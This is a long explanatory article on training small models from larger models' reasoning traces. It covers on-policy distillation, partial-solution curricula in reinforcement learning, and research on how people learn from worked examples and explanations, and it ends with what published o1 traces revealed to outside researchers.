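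Two more students learned from answers by GPT-6.1-SOL, an OpenAI model whose real traces were not available. One trained with generated Qwen-style traces and reached 59.2% and 60.1%. The other trained with traces from Zhang and colleagues' earlier method for reconstructing hidden reasoning and reached 3.7% and 6.6%. Wang describes those traces as generic numbered steps that often restated the answer instead of deriving it. The second student had reached 22.0% and 42.6% earlier in training, so the final scores exaggerate the difference, but the gap is large even with the earlier scores. This result agrees with the finding that traces written backwards from an answer are poor training material. It also suggests that a generator trained on real traces can avoid this problem even when it sees the answer.

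### Grading text that the student wrote

On-policy distillation goes further than rewriting, since the student writes all the training text itself. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher reads the attempt and calculates the probability that it would have given to each token. In the most common version, according to *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026), each token gets the score

$$A_t = \log P_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

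where *x* is the question and $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 0.5%, the score is −4.6, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 45% and the teacher 90%, the score is +0.7, and the token becomes more likely. The average score reaches its maximum of zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

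Unlike ordinary trace distillation, on-policy distillation teaches the student to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. The method resembles reinforcement learning but has the advantage of scoring every token, not just the final answer, according to *Stabilizing On-Policy Distillation for MLLM Reasoning with Global Normalization* (2026). The raw scores can make training unstable, according to the same paper, which proposes rescaling them within each batch.

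The method takes more compute than reusing a fixed set of traces, because the student has to write new attempts as it changes and the teacher has to read them. The standard version also gives every token the same weight. *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that this wastes effort, because tokens differ in how much they affect later steps and in whether the student can currently learn them.

This method doesn't require the teacher to write a trace, so a company could not prevent it just by hiding its model's reasoning. But the standard version needs the teacher's probability for each token of the student's text. Like training on soft targets, it is hindered when the company withholds those probabilities or the two models split text into different tokens. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) lists options for when the teacher returns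 only text: it can correct the student's attempt, criticise it, or choose the better of two attempts. These replies contain less information than a score for every token, but any model that answers questions can provide them.

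## Using partial traces on problems the student cannot yet solve

A student model learns nothing from reinforcement learning on a problem if all its attempts fail, and small students fail this way on a large share of hard problems. One remedy is to give the student the start of a solution written by a stronger model or a human, and have it finish the rest. As the student improves, the supplied part gets shorter until the student solves the whole problem itself.

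### Why reinforcement learning stalls

GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, weights each attempt by its group-relative advantage, which is the attempt's score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt fails, all the scores and their mean are 0, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so training software adds a tiny constant to it or skips the problem. The problem contributes nothing to the update for as long as every attempt fails.

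Student models often fail every attempt at a training problem. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report in *POPE* that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 32 attempts on more than half the problems in a common mathematics training set. They tried several ordinary remedies. Rewarding the model for more varied output made its text increasingly random without making more problems solvable. When they added easier problems, the model kept improving on what it could already solve but made less progress on the hard problems than when it trained on those alone.

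### Starting near the end of a solution

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the student gets each one right with probability 0.3. It gets all ten right with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about once in 169,000 attempts. With 16 attempts per group, only about one group in 10,600 would contain a success. If a stronger model's trace supplies the first eight steps, the student needs only the last two and succeeds with probability 0.3², or 9%. About 78% of groups would then contain at least one success.

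Once training has raised the last two steps to, say, 90% each, the trainer supplies only seven. The student then succeeds 0.3 × 0.9² = 24% of the time and can learn the eighth step. This continues backwards through the solution. When the student has to find even the first step, its chance of success is 0.3 × 0.9⁹, or about 12%. The chance never falls below 9% at any stage. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues make this argument in general form in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025). The argument assumes that the steps are independent and easy to tell apart, which is rarely true of real solutions.

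The idea comes from robotics. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes training a robot from positions close to its goal, then from positions progressively farther away. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, did the same with written solutions, cutting them at five or six points to create starting points. Moving strictly from the last cut to the first was only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning, because the student's performance dropped at each move. Training on all the starting points at once worked better, beating ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 4.1 points across eight reasoning tasks.

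Amani and colleagues developed AdaBack, which adjusts how much of the solution the student sees for each problem separately. If the student's average score on a problem reaches a threshold, AdaBack reveals less the next time, and otherwise it reveals more. They first tried it on a chain of 16 parity calculations, where a random output is right once in 65,536 tries. With AdaBack, a Llama model with a billion parameters learned the task from 1,024 examples in under 700 updates. When the same model instead imitated the examples and then went through ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned only the output format.

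On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that model scored 39.2% with AdaBack, only slightly better than the 36.7% it reached with fine-tuning on complete solutions followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. With ordinary reinforcement learning alone, it scored 7.9%. AdaBack helped more when the researchers joined pairs of GSM8K problems into longer ones. A 3-billion-parameter model then scored 49.2% with AdaBack, 42.7% with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and zero with reinforcement learning alone. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained nothing from AdaBack on GSM8K because it soon solved nearly all the training problems with ordinary reinforcement learning.

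### Partial solutions to competition problems

In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) selected competition problems that their student model almost never solved and gave it the first half of DeepSeek-R1's solution with each one. After 100 updates they cut the hint to the first quarter of the solution for another 1,900 updates. A final stage without hints brought no further improvement. The student, Nemotron-1.5B, was already a reasoning model. Its average score on five competition benchmarks, tested without hints, rose from 53.1% to 63.3%. Across the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, the number of problems it failed on all 32 attempts fell from 11 to 5. Some of the ten-point gain must come from the extra reinforcement learning rather than the hints, although the same training without hints made much slower progress on hard problems.

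The hints in this experiment came from R1's written solutions. Li, Lin and colleagues deliberately left out the traces, so hiding a model's traces would not stop anyone from using its solutions this way.

They also show theoretically that a hint covering half the difficulty cuts the number of attempts needed to roughly its square root. In the ten-step example, supplying five steps would reduce 169,000 attempts to about 412. The proof assumes that the student could occasionally write the hint itself, because learning to finish a solution would be of little use to a student that could never begin one.

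*BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds half of an expert solution to the question, but only after the student has tried alone and failed. It then lengthens this hint if every attempt still fails, or shortens it if every attempt succeeds, until some attempts succeed and others fail. The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning, with and without prior fine-tuning on all the expert solutions. NuminaMath-CoT is the harder of the two problem sets.

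| Student | Problems | Reinforcement learning only | Fine-tuning first | BREAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 59.0% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 68.1% | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | NuminaMath-CoT | 34.7% | 24.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NuminaMath-CoT | 47.5% | 53.7% | 64.7% |

On MATH, fine-tuning first worked just as well as BREAD. On the harder NuminaMath-CoT, fine-tuning made the smaller student worse, as in other studies of small students and difficult solutions. BREAD avoided this but helped the smaller student little, and only the larger student gained a lot. However, with the larger student, BREAD used expert solutions for only 37% of the problems in NuminaMath-CoT and 19% of those in MATH.

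Several of the many variants that appeared in 2026 adjust how much of the trace to reveal. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) changes the length of the supplied part during training to keep the student's success rate near a target, and eventually supplies none of the trace. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps an aided answer for training only if it scores higher than all the unaided ones. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) picks out the critical steps wherever they occur, because the opening may not be the right part to supply.

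Other variants change the source of the help. In *Beacon* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solves problems about images and writes hints that leave out the answers. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to read one of the student's failed attempts and write a hint aimed at that mistake. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) starts the student from the openings of existing correct traces, and shows that a fairly small collection is enough. Large developers use partial traces too. In the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese company Baidu describes attaching the first part of a reasoning trace to questions during reinforcement learning, to help its model with those it cannot solve.

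### What remains without the help

*POPE* has the clearest test of whether the gains last. Qu and colleagues chose problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. For each, they looked for the shortest opening of a human-written solution that led to at least one success. Half of the training examples included this opening. The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded without any help. HMMT is a university-run competition for school students, usually harder than AIME.

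| Training | The hard training problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Imitating complete human solutions | 2.0% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13.6% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Partial solutions | 15.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary, with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Partial solutions, with 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

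The gains survive, and some carry over to new problems, but they are modest next to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves. On AIME 2025, the 3.5-point lead is about one problem, and it disappears once the training set includes easy problems. The lead on HMMT is more robust. Ordinary reinforcement learning also reached 13.6% on problems chosen because the student had failed them 128 times in a row, which means that many of them were very hard for this student but not impossible. Partial solutions mattered most in the mixed training set, where ordinary training almost abandoned the hard problems.

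Qu and colleagues think practice at finishing solutions helps a student start them because reasoning models go back over what they have been given. A student that restates and checks the supplied opening passes through ideas it could also have reached alone, and learns how to continue from there. To test this, they told the student to carry on without repeating or paraphrasing the opening. Its results improved when it was given an opening but got worse when it wasn't, as their explanation predicts.

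In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 64 programming problems and tested it on increasingly distant ones, from the same problems in another programming language to unrelated problems. Among students that had learned about 70% of the training problems, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score on unrelated problems from 22% to 34%, while imitating reference traces left it at 20%. Adding hints to reinforcement learning helped the student learn the training problems faster but reduced its improvement on distant ones. This is a concern for partial-trace methods, although 64 problems is a tiny training set, and *QuestA* and *POPE* both found gains on competitions not used in training.

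### Whole traces among the student's attempts

A trainer can also put a complete teacher trace into the group and let the student learn from it directly. LUFFY, the method in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), combines one DeepSeek-R1 trace with seven of the student's own attempts. It calculates the advantages over all eight, without dividing by the standard deviation. If all seven attempts fail, the mean score is 1/8, so the teacher's trace gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero and the teacher's trace has no effect.

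In a first version, the student mostly reinforced the parts of the trace to which it already assigned a high probability, and soon stopped improving. Yan and colleagues corrected this by giving unlikely tokens more weight and likely tokens less. A token with a 1% probability under the student now has about eight times its previous influence, and one with a 50% probability has about a quarter.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the student, LUFFY averaged 50.1% on six mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 45.5%, and fine-tuning on the traces followed by reinforcement learning averaged 48.2%. On a set of hard problems, a Llama student's rewards fell to zero with ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily with LUFFY.

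The comparison with fine-tuning turned out to be wrong. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced the weak fine-tuning results to two bugs in widely used training software. The more serious one discarded most of each batch before each parameter update. With both bugs fixed, fine-tuning alone on the same traces scored 52.2%, and reinforcement learning afterwards raised this to 57.0%. None of the five mixed methods compared had reported more than 53.2%. One of these, Prefix-RFT, has the student continue from the opening of a trace, so the correction also affects partial-trace methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, the corrected pipeline scored 43.7%, compared with 21.5% for the best mixed method.

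So the best-supported approach for a developer with tens of thousands of full traces is to train on them first and then use reinforcement learning. This also prevents much of the stalling. After fine-tuning, the Llama student earned about 60% of the possible reward at the start of reinforcement learning, whereas the mixed methods began near zero. Limozin and colleagues did not test *QuestA*, *BREAD* or *POPE*. Partial solutions still make sense for problems like those in *POPE*, which came with human solutions that made poor training targets, but *BREAD*'s lead over fine-tuning is worth rechecking.

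### Justifications written from the answer

Sometimes a trainer has the correct answer to a problem but no worked solution. In STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022), the student attempts each problem and is fine-tuned on the attempts that reach the correct answer. When the student fails, the trainer gives it the answer and has it write a justification, which is also used as training text.

In principle, this is a shortcut to the rare successful attempts. For a question *x*, trace *r* and correct answer *y*, Bayes' rule gives

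$$P(r \mid x, y) \propto P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r)$$

The right-hand side describes the traces left after the student makes a huge number of unaided attempts and keeps the successes. Sampling from the left-hand side would produce the same traces without the 169,000 attempts. But a model given the answer in its prompt does not reliably write such traces, and may instead write a justification of the answer. A partial trace avoids this problem because the student still has to find the ending, which the trainer can check.

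The evidence on these justifications is mixed. The study that found a loss of 16.2 points on MATH500 gave the answers to a teacher, so it did not test STaR directly. *Beyond the Answer* also tests a STaR-style method. With this method, Qwen3-8B scored 51.0% on MuSiQue, the source of the training questions, about five points lower than after training on final answers alone. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it scored 61.3%, about 13 points higher than with final answers alone. On QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts, training on justifications lowered the score from 62.3% to 58.7%, while training on final answers alone lowered it to 52.3%. Justifications may do less harm on these benchmarks than in mathematics because the questions come with documents in which the student can find the missing links.

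### Hints without training

A small model can also use part of a larger model's trace while answering, without further training. Zhang, Huang and colleagues added increasing portions of an expert solution to each of 200 NuminaMath-CoT questions, and the accuracy of an off-the-shelf Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose with the length of the hint. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model that does not normally write long traces solved 36% to 50% of problems alone, and a few steps from a reasoning trace let it solve another 23% to 33%.

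On 68% to 75% of the problems in *Hint Tuning*, the model could succeed with a certain number of steps from the trace and then fail when it received more. *Max Out GRPO Signal* reports that the overall success rate rises almost steadily with the length of the supplied part, which can happen even when results on single problems go up and down. The early steps were the most useful, which suggests that they mainly pointed the model toward the right approach.

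This kind of help is specific to the problem. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues put a worked solution into the prompt of their untrained programming model. A solution to the same problem told as a different story raised the model's score from 29% to 63%, but a solution to another problem that called for the same type of algorithm lowered the score from 24% to 17%. A larger model would therefore have to begin the solution to every new problem before the smaller one could benefit, and the only saving would be the part that the smaller model completes.

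## What research on human learning says about worked solutions

People usually learn more from seeing an explanation than from seeing only the answer. The advantage is modest and clearest on new problems. Almost all the evidence comes from short, tidy explanations, which are very different from the traces that reasoning models write.

The argument for expecting more from traces is an analogy with apprenticeship. Hanneke and colleagues open their paper by imagining someone who wants to learn mathematics from a master. The student could see only the master's theorems and polished proofs, or also watch the work behind them, including test cases, half-built ideas and abandoned approaches. A polished proof shows that each step is valid but rarely explains how anyone thought of it. A student who watches the work can also learn how the master chooses what to try, notices that it is failing and decides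 when to give up, which are the skills that matter most on a problem nobody has solved yet.

This argument claims that steps teach more than results and that a messy search teaches more than a polished proof. Hanneke and colleagues' theorems compare whole traces with final answers alone, so they don't address the second claim. Education researchers have also mostly studied the value of steps. Their "worked examples" resemble a model's written solution, so they provide little evidence about the value of false starts.

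### Worked examples against practice problems

In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985), John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that learners who studied a solved example before each similar problem did better than those who solved every problem themselves. This challenged mathematics teachers' long-held assumption that students learn to solve problems by solving a lot of them. In his notes on the paper, Andy Matuschak traces Sweller and Cooper's idea to two earlier lines of research. Studies of chess players suggested that expertise consists largely of stored patterns, or schemas, and studies of puzzles suggested that searching for a solution interferes with learning such patterns.

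Cognitive load theory, which grew out of this work, attributes the result to the limits of working memory, which can hold only a little information at once. Suppose a beginner has to solve (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *d* for *a*. They have to remember the equation and the goal, work out how they differ, find a step that reduces the difference, and repeat. They may reach the answer without noticing what kind of problem it was. A worked example (multiplying by *c*, then subtracting *b* to get *a* = *cd* − *b*) removes the need to search for steps and frees working memory for learning the pattern.

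*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 results from 55 studies of learners from elementary school to university. On average, learners given worked examples scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than the comparison group (*g* = 0.48). If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner with worked examples would score higher than about 68% of the comparison group.

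*A Meta-Analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same analysis, reported an average effect of 0.43. Its 185 results ranged from −1.80 to 4.66, and 41 of them were negative. About 94% of the variation could not be explained by chance, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect in any particular lesson.

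The studies compared worked examples with standard practices such as solving practice problems, according to the University of Delaware, where most of the researchers work. They therefore show that studying a solution can beat trying to find one, but not that a solution teaches more than an answer does. For models, the nearest equivalent is the choice between training on a teacher's solutions and reinforcement learning, where the student makes its own attempts. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model also beat the copy that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. In both cases, searching for solutions is an inefficient way to learn when most attempts fail.

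### Explanations against answers

Research on feedback compares explanations with answers more directly. After learners attempt a question, a computer tells them only whether they were right, gives them the correct answer, or gives elaborated feedback, such as an explanation. *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students' learning outcomes* (Van der Kleij et al., 2015) combined 70 results from 40 studies. The average effect was 0.05 for right-or-wrong feedback, 0.32 for the correct answer and 0.49 for elaborated feedback.

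On these figures, a bare answer helps about two thirds as much as an explanation. The gap of 0.17 is a rough estimate because the averages come from different sets of studies and individual results ranged from −0.78 to 2.29. Explanations were especially advantageous when the test required more than recall.

Researchers can miss the advantage of explanations over correct answers if they only repeat questions people have already seen. Butler, Godbole and Marsh (2012), in *Explanation feedback is better than correct answer feedback for promoting transfer*, had people read passages and answer short questions about them. After each question, participants received the correct answer, an explanation or nothing. Two days later, they took a test that mixed the old questions with new ones on the same concepts. Explanations worked better than correct answers on the new questions, but no better on the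 old ones. Butler and colleagues point out that most earlier studies had only repeated the original questions, which may be why those studies found so little benefit from explanations.

Models show a similar pattern. In *Beyond the Answer*, a student model trained on final answers almost matched the best trace-based method on the benchmark that supplied its training questions, but fell well behind it on two related benchmarks.

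Mertens, Finn and Lindner (2022), in *Effects of computer-based feedback on lower- and higher-order learning outcomes*, ranked types of feedback with a network meta-analysis, which can compare two methods that few experiments have tested side by side. For example, if some experiments compare explanations with no feedback, and others compare correct answers with no feedback, the difference between the two effects gives an indirect estimate of how explanations compare with answers. Across 163 results from 77 experiments, elaborated feedback was the most likely to rank first for both recall and transfer. This is a little more favourable to explanations than Butler and colleagues' finding of a tie on repeated questions. However, elaborated feedback also includes hints and pointers to the textbook, which may work differently from full solutions.

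*Math Education with Large Language Models*, by Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), is the closest test for mathematics. They recruited about 1,200 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to practise problems from the SAT, an American university admissions test. Some participants saw only the correct answers, while others also saw explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-4. Everyone then answered similar new questions without help. Those who had seen explanations did better, and the benefit was largest for those who had tried each problem first. Kumar and colleagues also found that participants adopted the explanations' strategies, which suggests they learned a method and did not just get more practice. As The Decoder's *From AI to A+* notes, the experiment measured only short-term learning on multiple-choice questions, and no group received ordinary textbook explanations.

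People also need to be able to use an explanation. In one of Kumar and colleagues' problems, GPT-4 gave a correct but obscure formula. When the researchers told it to act like a tutor, it instead suggested choosing a value for the unspecified number, and such explanations seemed to help slightly more. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to teach people a strategy that a machine had learned. People given explanations from an automated system did no better than those who learned alone. People given concise explanations by experts did better than both groups, but only in an exploratory subgroup analysis.

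### Learners who already know the method

Worked examples help beginners most. As learners gain knowledge, the benefit shrinks and can become a disadvantage, which Slava Kalyuga and colleagues call the expertise reversal effect. According to cognitive load theory, knowledgeable learners already have a method, and reconciling it with the supplied steps takes up working memory for no gain. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because many of the studies measure mental load by asking people how hard a task felt, and boredom could produce the same result. The effect is also not universal. Nievelstein and colleagues found that worked examples of legal cases helped both new and advanced law students, possibly because legal reasoning has no fixed procedure to master.

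Teachers can reduce the problem by removing steps from the examples as the learner improves, a method called fading. Salden, Aleven and colleagues found that removing steps on a fixed schedule worked better than ordinary problem-solving, and that adapting the schedule to each learner worked better still. AdaBack does much the same for models by revealing less of a solution after the student succeeds. Even beginners may not need every step, since Fred Paas found that learners who received half-finished solutions did as well on later problems as those who received complete ones.

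Prior knowledge matters for models too. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that distillation usually made instruction-tuned Qwen students worse at mathematics, where they were already strong, but helped on puzzles they could rarely solve. This looks like expertise reversal, though the cause is probably different. Redundant steps strain a person's attention, while further training may overwrite what a model already does well.

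The analogy works less well for long traces. Very small models often do better with short solutions, whereas a simple reading of expertise reversal would predict that the weakest students gain most from the most detailed ones. Human beginners might also do better with short solutions. Worked examples for them are short by design, and a child learning fractions is unlikely to benefit from 6,000 words of a mathematician's false starts and corrections.

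In Barbieri and colleagues' analysis, worked examples that prompted learners to explain each step to themselves had a smaller effect than those without such prompts. Earlier research had found that successful students explain steps to themselves unprompted, so one might expect the prompts to help. The prompts may take time that learners would otherwise spend on more examples. The studies with and without prompts may also have differed in other ways.

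*Practice Less, Explain More* (2026) describes an experiment with 92 people learning calculus. One group explained its reasoning in its own words and received feedback from a language model. In the same time, it completed far fewer practice problems than a group that did not practise explaining. On new problems that lacked enough information for a solution, the first group's explanations still scored 11.9 percentage points higher. It also chose the right option more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

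### Mistakes and false starts

None of these studies tests whether learners benefit from seeing a search for a solution go wrong. The nearest classroom equivalent is the erroneous example, a solution with a mistake in it. Barbieri and colleagues found larger effects in studies that used only correct examples than in those that used incorrect examples or a mixture. But the type of example made no significant difference in the earlier version of the analysis, so this result may depend on which studies are included.

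*A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) found a weak effect in the other direction. Across 177 results from 42 papers, erroneous examples outperformed the alternatives by 0.136 standard deviations. The alternatives included solving problems as well as studying correct examples, so the two analyses may not conflict. Erroneous examples helped more when learners received an explanation of the error or had to write one. An algebra study, *Evoking Learning by Examples through Reducing Misconceptions and Highlighting Procedures* (Barbieri and Silla, 2023), suggests a reason. Incorrect examples led students to give more principled explanations of the procedures, and this accounted for the benefit to their problem-solving.

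Students may learn about as much from finding mistakes in a solution as from solving the problem themselves. Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026), in *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, divided 220 students in a university algorithms course into two groups. On the hardest problem of each assignment, one group wrote its own solution while the other found the errors in a ChatGPT solution, and the groups swapped roles halfway through the course. Exam results did not differ significantly, even on questions designed to match the homework. But this problem carried only 10 of the 100 points in each assignment, so a real difference in learning might not have shown up in the exams.

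The best evidence for the apprenticeship argument comes from the board game Go, where AI overtook the strongest human players. Professional players could study the moves of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo after it beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In October 2017 they got access to Leela Zero, an open-source program that also showed the alternatives it had considered, its estimate of the chance of winning after each, and how it expected play to continue. Leela Zero's output is much closer to a reasoning trace than a worked example is, because it includes the rejected moves.

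Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players between 2014 and 2020. They used the Go program Leela Zero to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move played and after the move the program ranked best. On average, the program's move gave a chance about 3.5 percentage points higher. This gap hardly changed after AlphaGo's victory but fell clearly after Leela Zero was released. Players doing military service, who had little access to such programs, showed no comparable improvement.

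That comparison is good evidence that access to Leela Zero made players better, but it does not show that the visible reasoning was responsible, because players could also get the program's preferred move in any position, including positions from their own games. AlphaGo's published games did not allow this. The improvement was also confined to each player's first 50 moves, where similar positions recur across games and players can memorise good replies. Better reasoning should have helped later in the game too, although Shin and colleagues suggest that positions there may be too complex and varied to learn from. The essayist Henrik Karlsson connects the result to cognitive apprenticeship, the theory that people struggle to learn mental skills because they cannot watch them being performed, but he doubts that this explains the improvement.

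People seem to find a language model's traces much less useful. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained models on four kinds of reasoning and had people rate each kind out of 5.

| Reasoning shown | Easy to follow | Mental demand | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's traces | 3.46 | 4.65 | 4.58 |
| Summaries of those traces | 4.54 | 2.87 | 2.04 |
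| Explanations written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 | 2.42 |
| Short correct traces built from rules | 4.84 | 2.31 | 2.42 |

The order was nearly reversed for models, and the short, correct traces that people found easiest to follow were among the worst to train on.

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of a law school admission test, along with an AI's answers. People who read the full trace before the answer did worse than those who saw only the answer. A summary did not affect performance but increased trust in the AI. Neither experiment tested what people learned, so a long trace could still teach something to a patient reader. But readers do appear to have too much to keep in mind at once, as cognitive load theory predicts.

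### Where models differ from people

Working memory limits models much less than it limits people. A transformer can refer directly to any earlier token in its context window, so an abandoned idea from 3,000 tokens ago need not crowd out the current step. Training also adjusts the model on every token of the trace, including the parts a human reader would skim. The main reason to give people short, clean solutions therefore applies only weakly to large models. Very small models have trouble with long traces, but the cause seems more likely to be a limited ability to represent the reasoning than a lack of short-term memory.

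Answers also affect people and models differently. An answer key helps human students. In the feedback studies, people had usually attempted the question before they saw the answer, so they could compare it with their own working and look for the mistake. Learning that the answer is −1/3 does not stop anyone from working through the next problem. But supervised fine-tuning on bare answers trains a model to skip the working, which can ruin a capable model.

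Right-or-wrong marks had almost no effect on people (an effect size of 0.05), but they are the basis of the reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1. Each mark contains very little information, but a model can collect a huge number of them, while a person in a feedback study typically gets one attempt at each question.

People and models differ less in their tolerance of mistakes than the experiments on damaged traces might suggest. In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues showed some participants explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. These participants learned less than those who saw correct explanations but more than those who saw only the correct answers. A flawed explanation can evidently teach a person a sound method too. Yu and colleagues' models were even more tolerant, but they had thousands of examples over which unrelated errors could cancel out,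 whereas a person who sees five examples does not.

Models may also need less help than people to learn from an error. *No Need for Explanations* (2025) tested models given examples in the prompt, without further training. Adding wrong answers alongside the correct ones improved performance more than adding extra correct answers, even though the prompt didn't explain the mistakes. In Alemdag and colleagues' analysis, people learned more from an erroneous example when the mistake was explained.

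## What a trace reveals that an answer does not

A reasoning trace gives its readers three things that a bare answer does not. It gives a rival step-by-step solutions for training a student model. It shows engineers how the system works through a problem, which they can study to try to build a similar system. It may also reveal other information in the model's context, such as confidential instructions or a customer's medical history.

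These disclosures require very different numbers of traces. The student model in *s1* learned from 1,000 traces, while one research group planned its imitation of OpenAI's o1 after studying eight. A single trace can expose someone's diagnosis. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published a few examples and hid the rest. A company that does this keeps nearly all of its training material private but may still reveal how its model approaches problems.

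### What outsiders learned from eight traces

OpenAI's o1 announcement included eight sample traces, on tasks ranging from English comprehension to multi-step mathematics. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li et al., 2024) counted the tokens, lines and keywords in each. Harder problems had longer traces, in which words such as "consider", "if" and "possible" were more common. These words often mark a choice between approaches. "Wait" and "alternatively" marked places where o1 reconsidered.

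Two doctoral students in mathematics then mapped o1's steps on a problem about a polynomial *p*. Its highest power is 2*n*, with a coefficient of 1, and *n* is even. The equation *p*(1/*x*) = *x*² holds for every whole number from −*n* to *n* except zero, and the task is to find the other real solutions. The final answer is *x* = ±1/*n*!. To get there, o1 cleared the fractions and factorised the result:

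$$s(x) = x^{2n}\,p(1/x) - x^{2n+2} = (x^2-1)(x^2-4)\cdots(x^2-n^2)\,h(x)$$

The remaining factor *h* had to be quadratic, so o1 tried −*x*² + *bx* + *c*. It then approached the polynomial another way and compared the highest powers, which ruled out the middle term *bx*. Setting *x* to zero gave *c* = 1/(*n*!)², and a last check confirmed that the solutions were real. A mathematician who saw only the answer ±1/*n*! could check it, but would learn little about how to solve the next problem.

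Qin and colleagues hypothesized that o1's strength came from exploring, checking and backtracking, and that training data should include the wrong turns. To produce such data, they built trees of possible solution steps, scored each step, and wrote up routes that followed a wrong branch before returning to the right one. They trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on only 327 examples. Both versions solved about 40 more of the 500 problems in MATH500 (8 percentage points) than they did after conventional training on direct solutions.

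So a few traces can give engineers a useful idea. The idea of leaving the mistakes in was simple enough to spot in eight examples, and the later experiments with shuffled and deleted steps support it. Agents' traces can reveal more because they also show when a model opens a file or runs a program and what it does with the result. The first version of o1 available to developers had no access to tools, so its traces could not show this.

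### Copying o1 without understanding it

In November 2024, the same group reported an easier route in the second part of *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024). They prompted o1 to write long chains of thought and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on tens of thousands of them. The student model solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and scored 87.2% on MATH500, compared with 12 problems and 85.5% for o1-preview.

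A lead of one AIME problem means little, and the student remained far behind o1-mini, which solved 21 and was apparently its teacher. The paper gives no score for the Qwen model before training. The group had also first trained the model on detailed solutions rewritten by another OpenAI model, so o1's contribution is uncertain.

It is also unclear how closely the training text resembled o1's hidden traces. Huang and colleagues say that getting long chains out of o1 took careful prompting, because OpenAI restricted access to the model's internal reasoning. They did not publish the full procedure, citing OpenAI's terms of use. Some of the chains may have been closer to long written solutions than to the hidden traces.

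Huang and colleagues warn against the method that worked for them. They argue that a model trained by copying cannot surpass its teacher, that undisclosed copying makes it hard to judge other groups' technical claims, and that young researchers who rely on it do not learn to solve problems from first principles. The limit on performance is less strict than they suggest, because reinforcement learning can improve a student after it has learned from traces. The experiments in the first paper were an attempt to work out how o1 reasoned, and they gained 8 points over ordinary training. Those in the second required no theory of o1, yet they produced a model about as good as o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks.

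Traces do not carry over everything a developer has trained into a model. They can teach a habit of considering alternatives, which can help with safety but does not replace safety training. When Huang and colleagues trained a general Qwen model on about 5,000 of o1's reflective samples and their Chinese translations, its score fell from 92% to 86.5% on one set of safety questions and rose slightly on another. Asked about charging an electric bicycle in a corridor, the original model discussed only theft, whereas the trained one gave a safer answer.

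### What traces do not show about training

A trace reveals some of how a model approaches a problem, but little about how the company built the model. Developers sometimes fear that traces will reveal their methods, and that fear is only partly justified.

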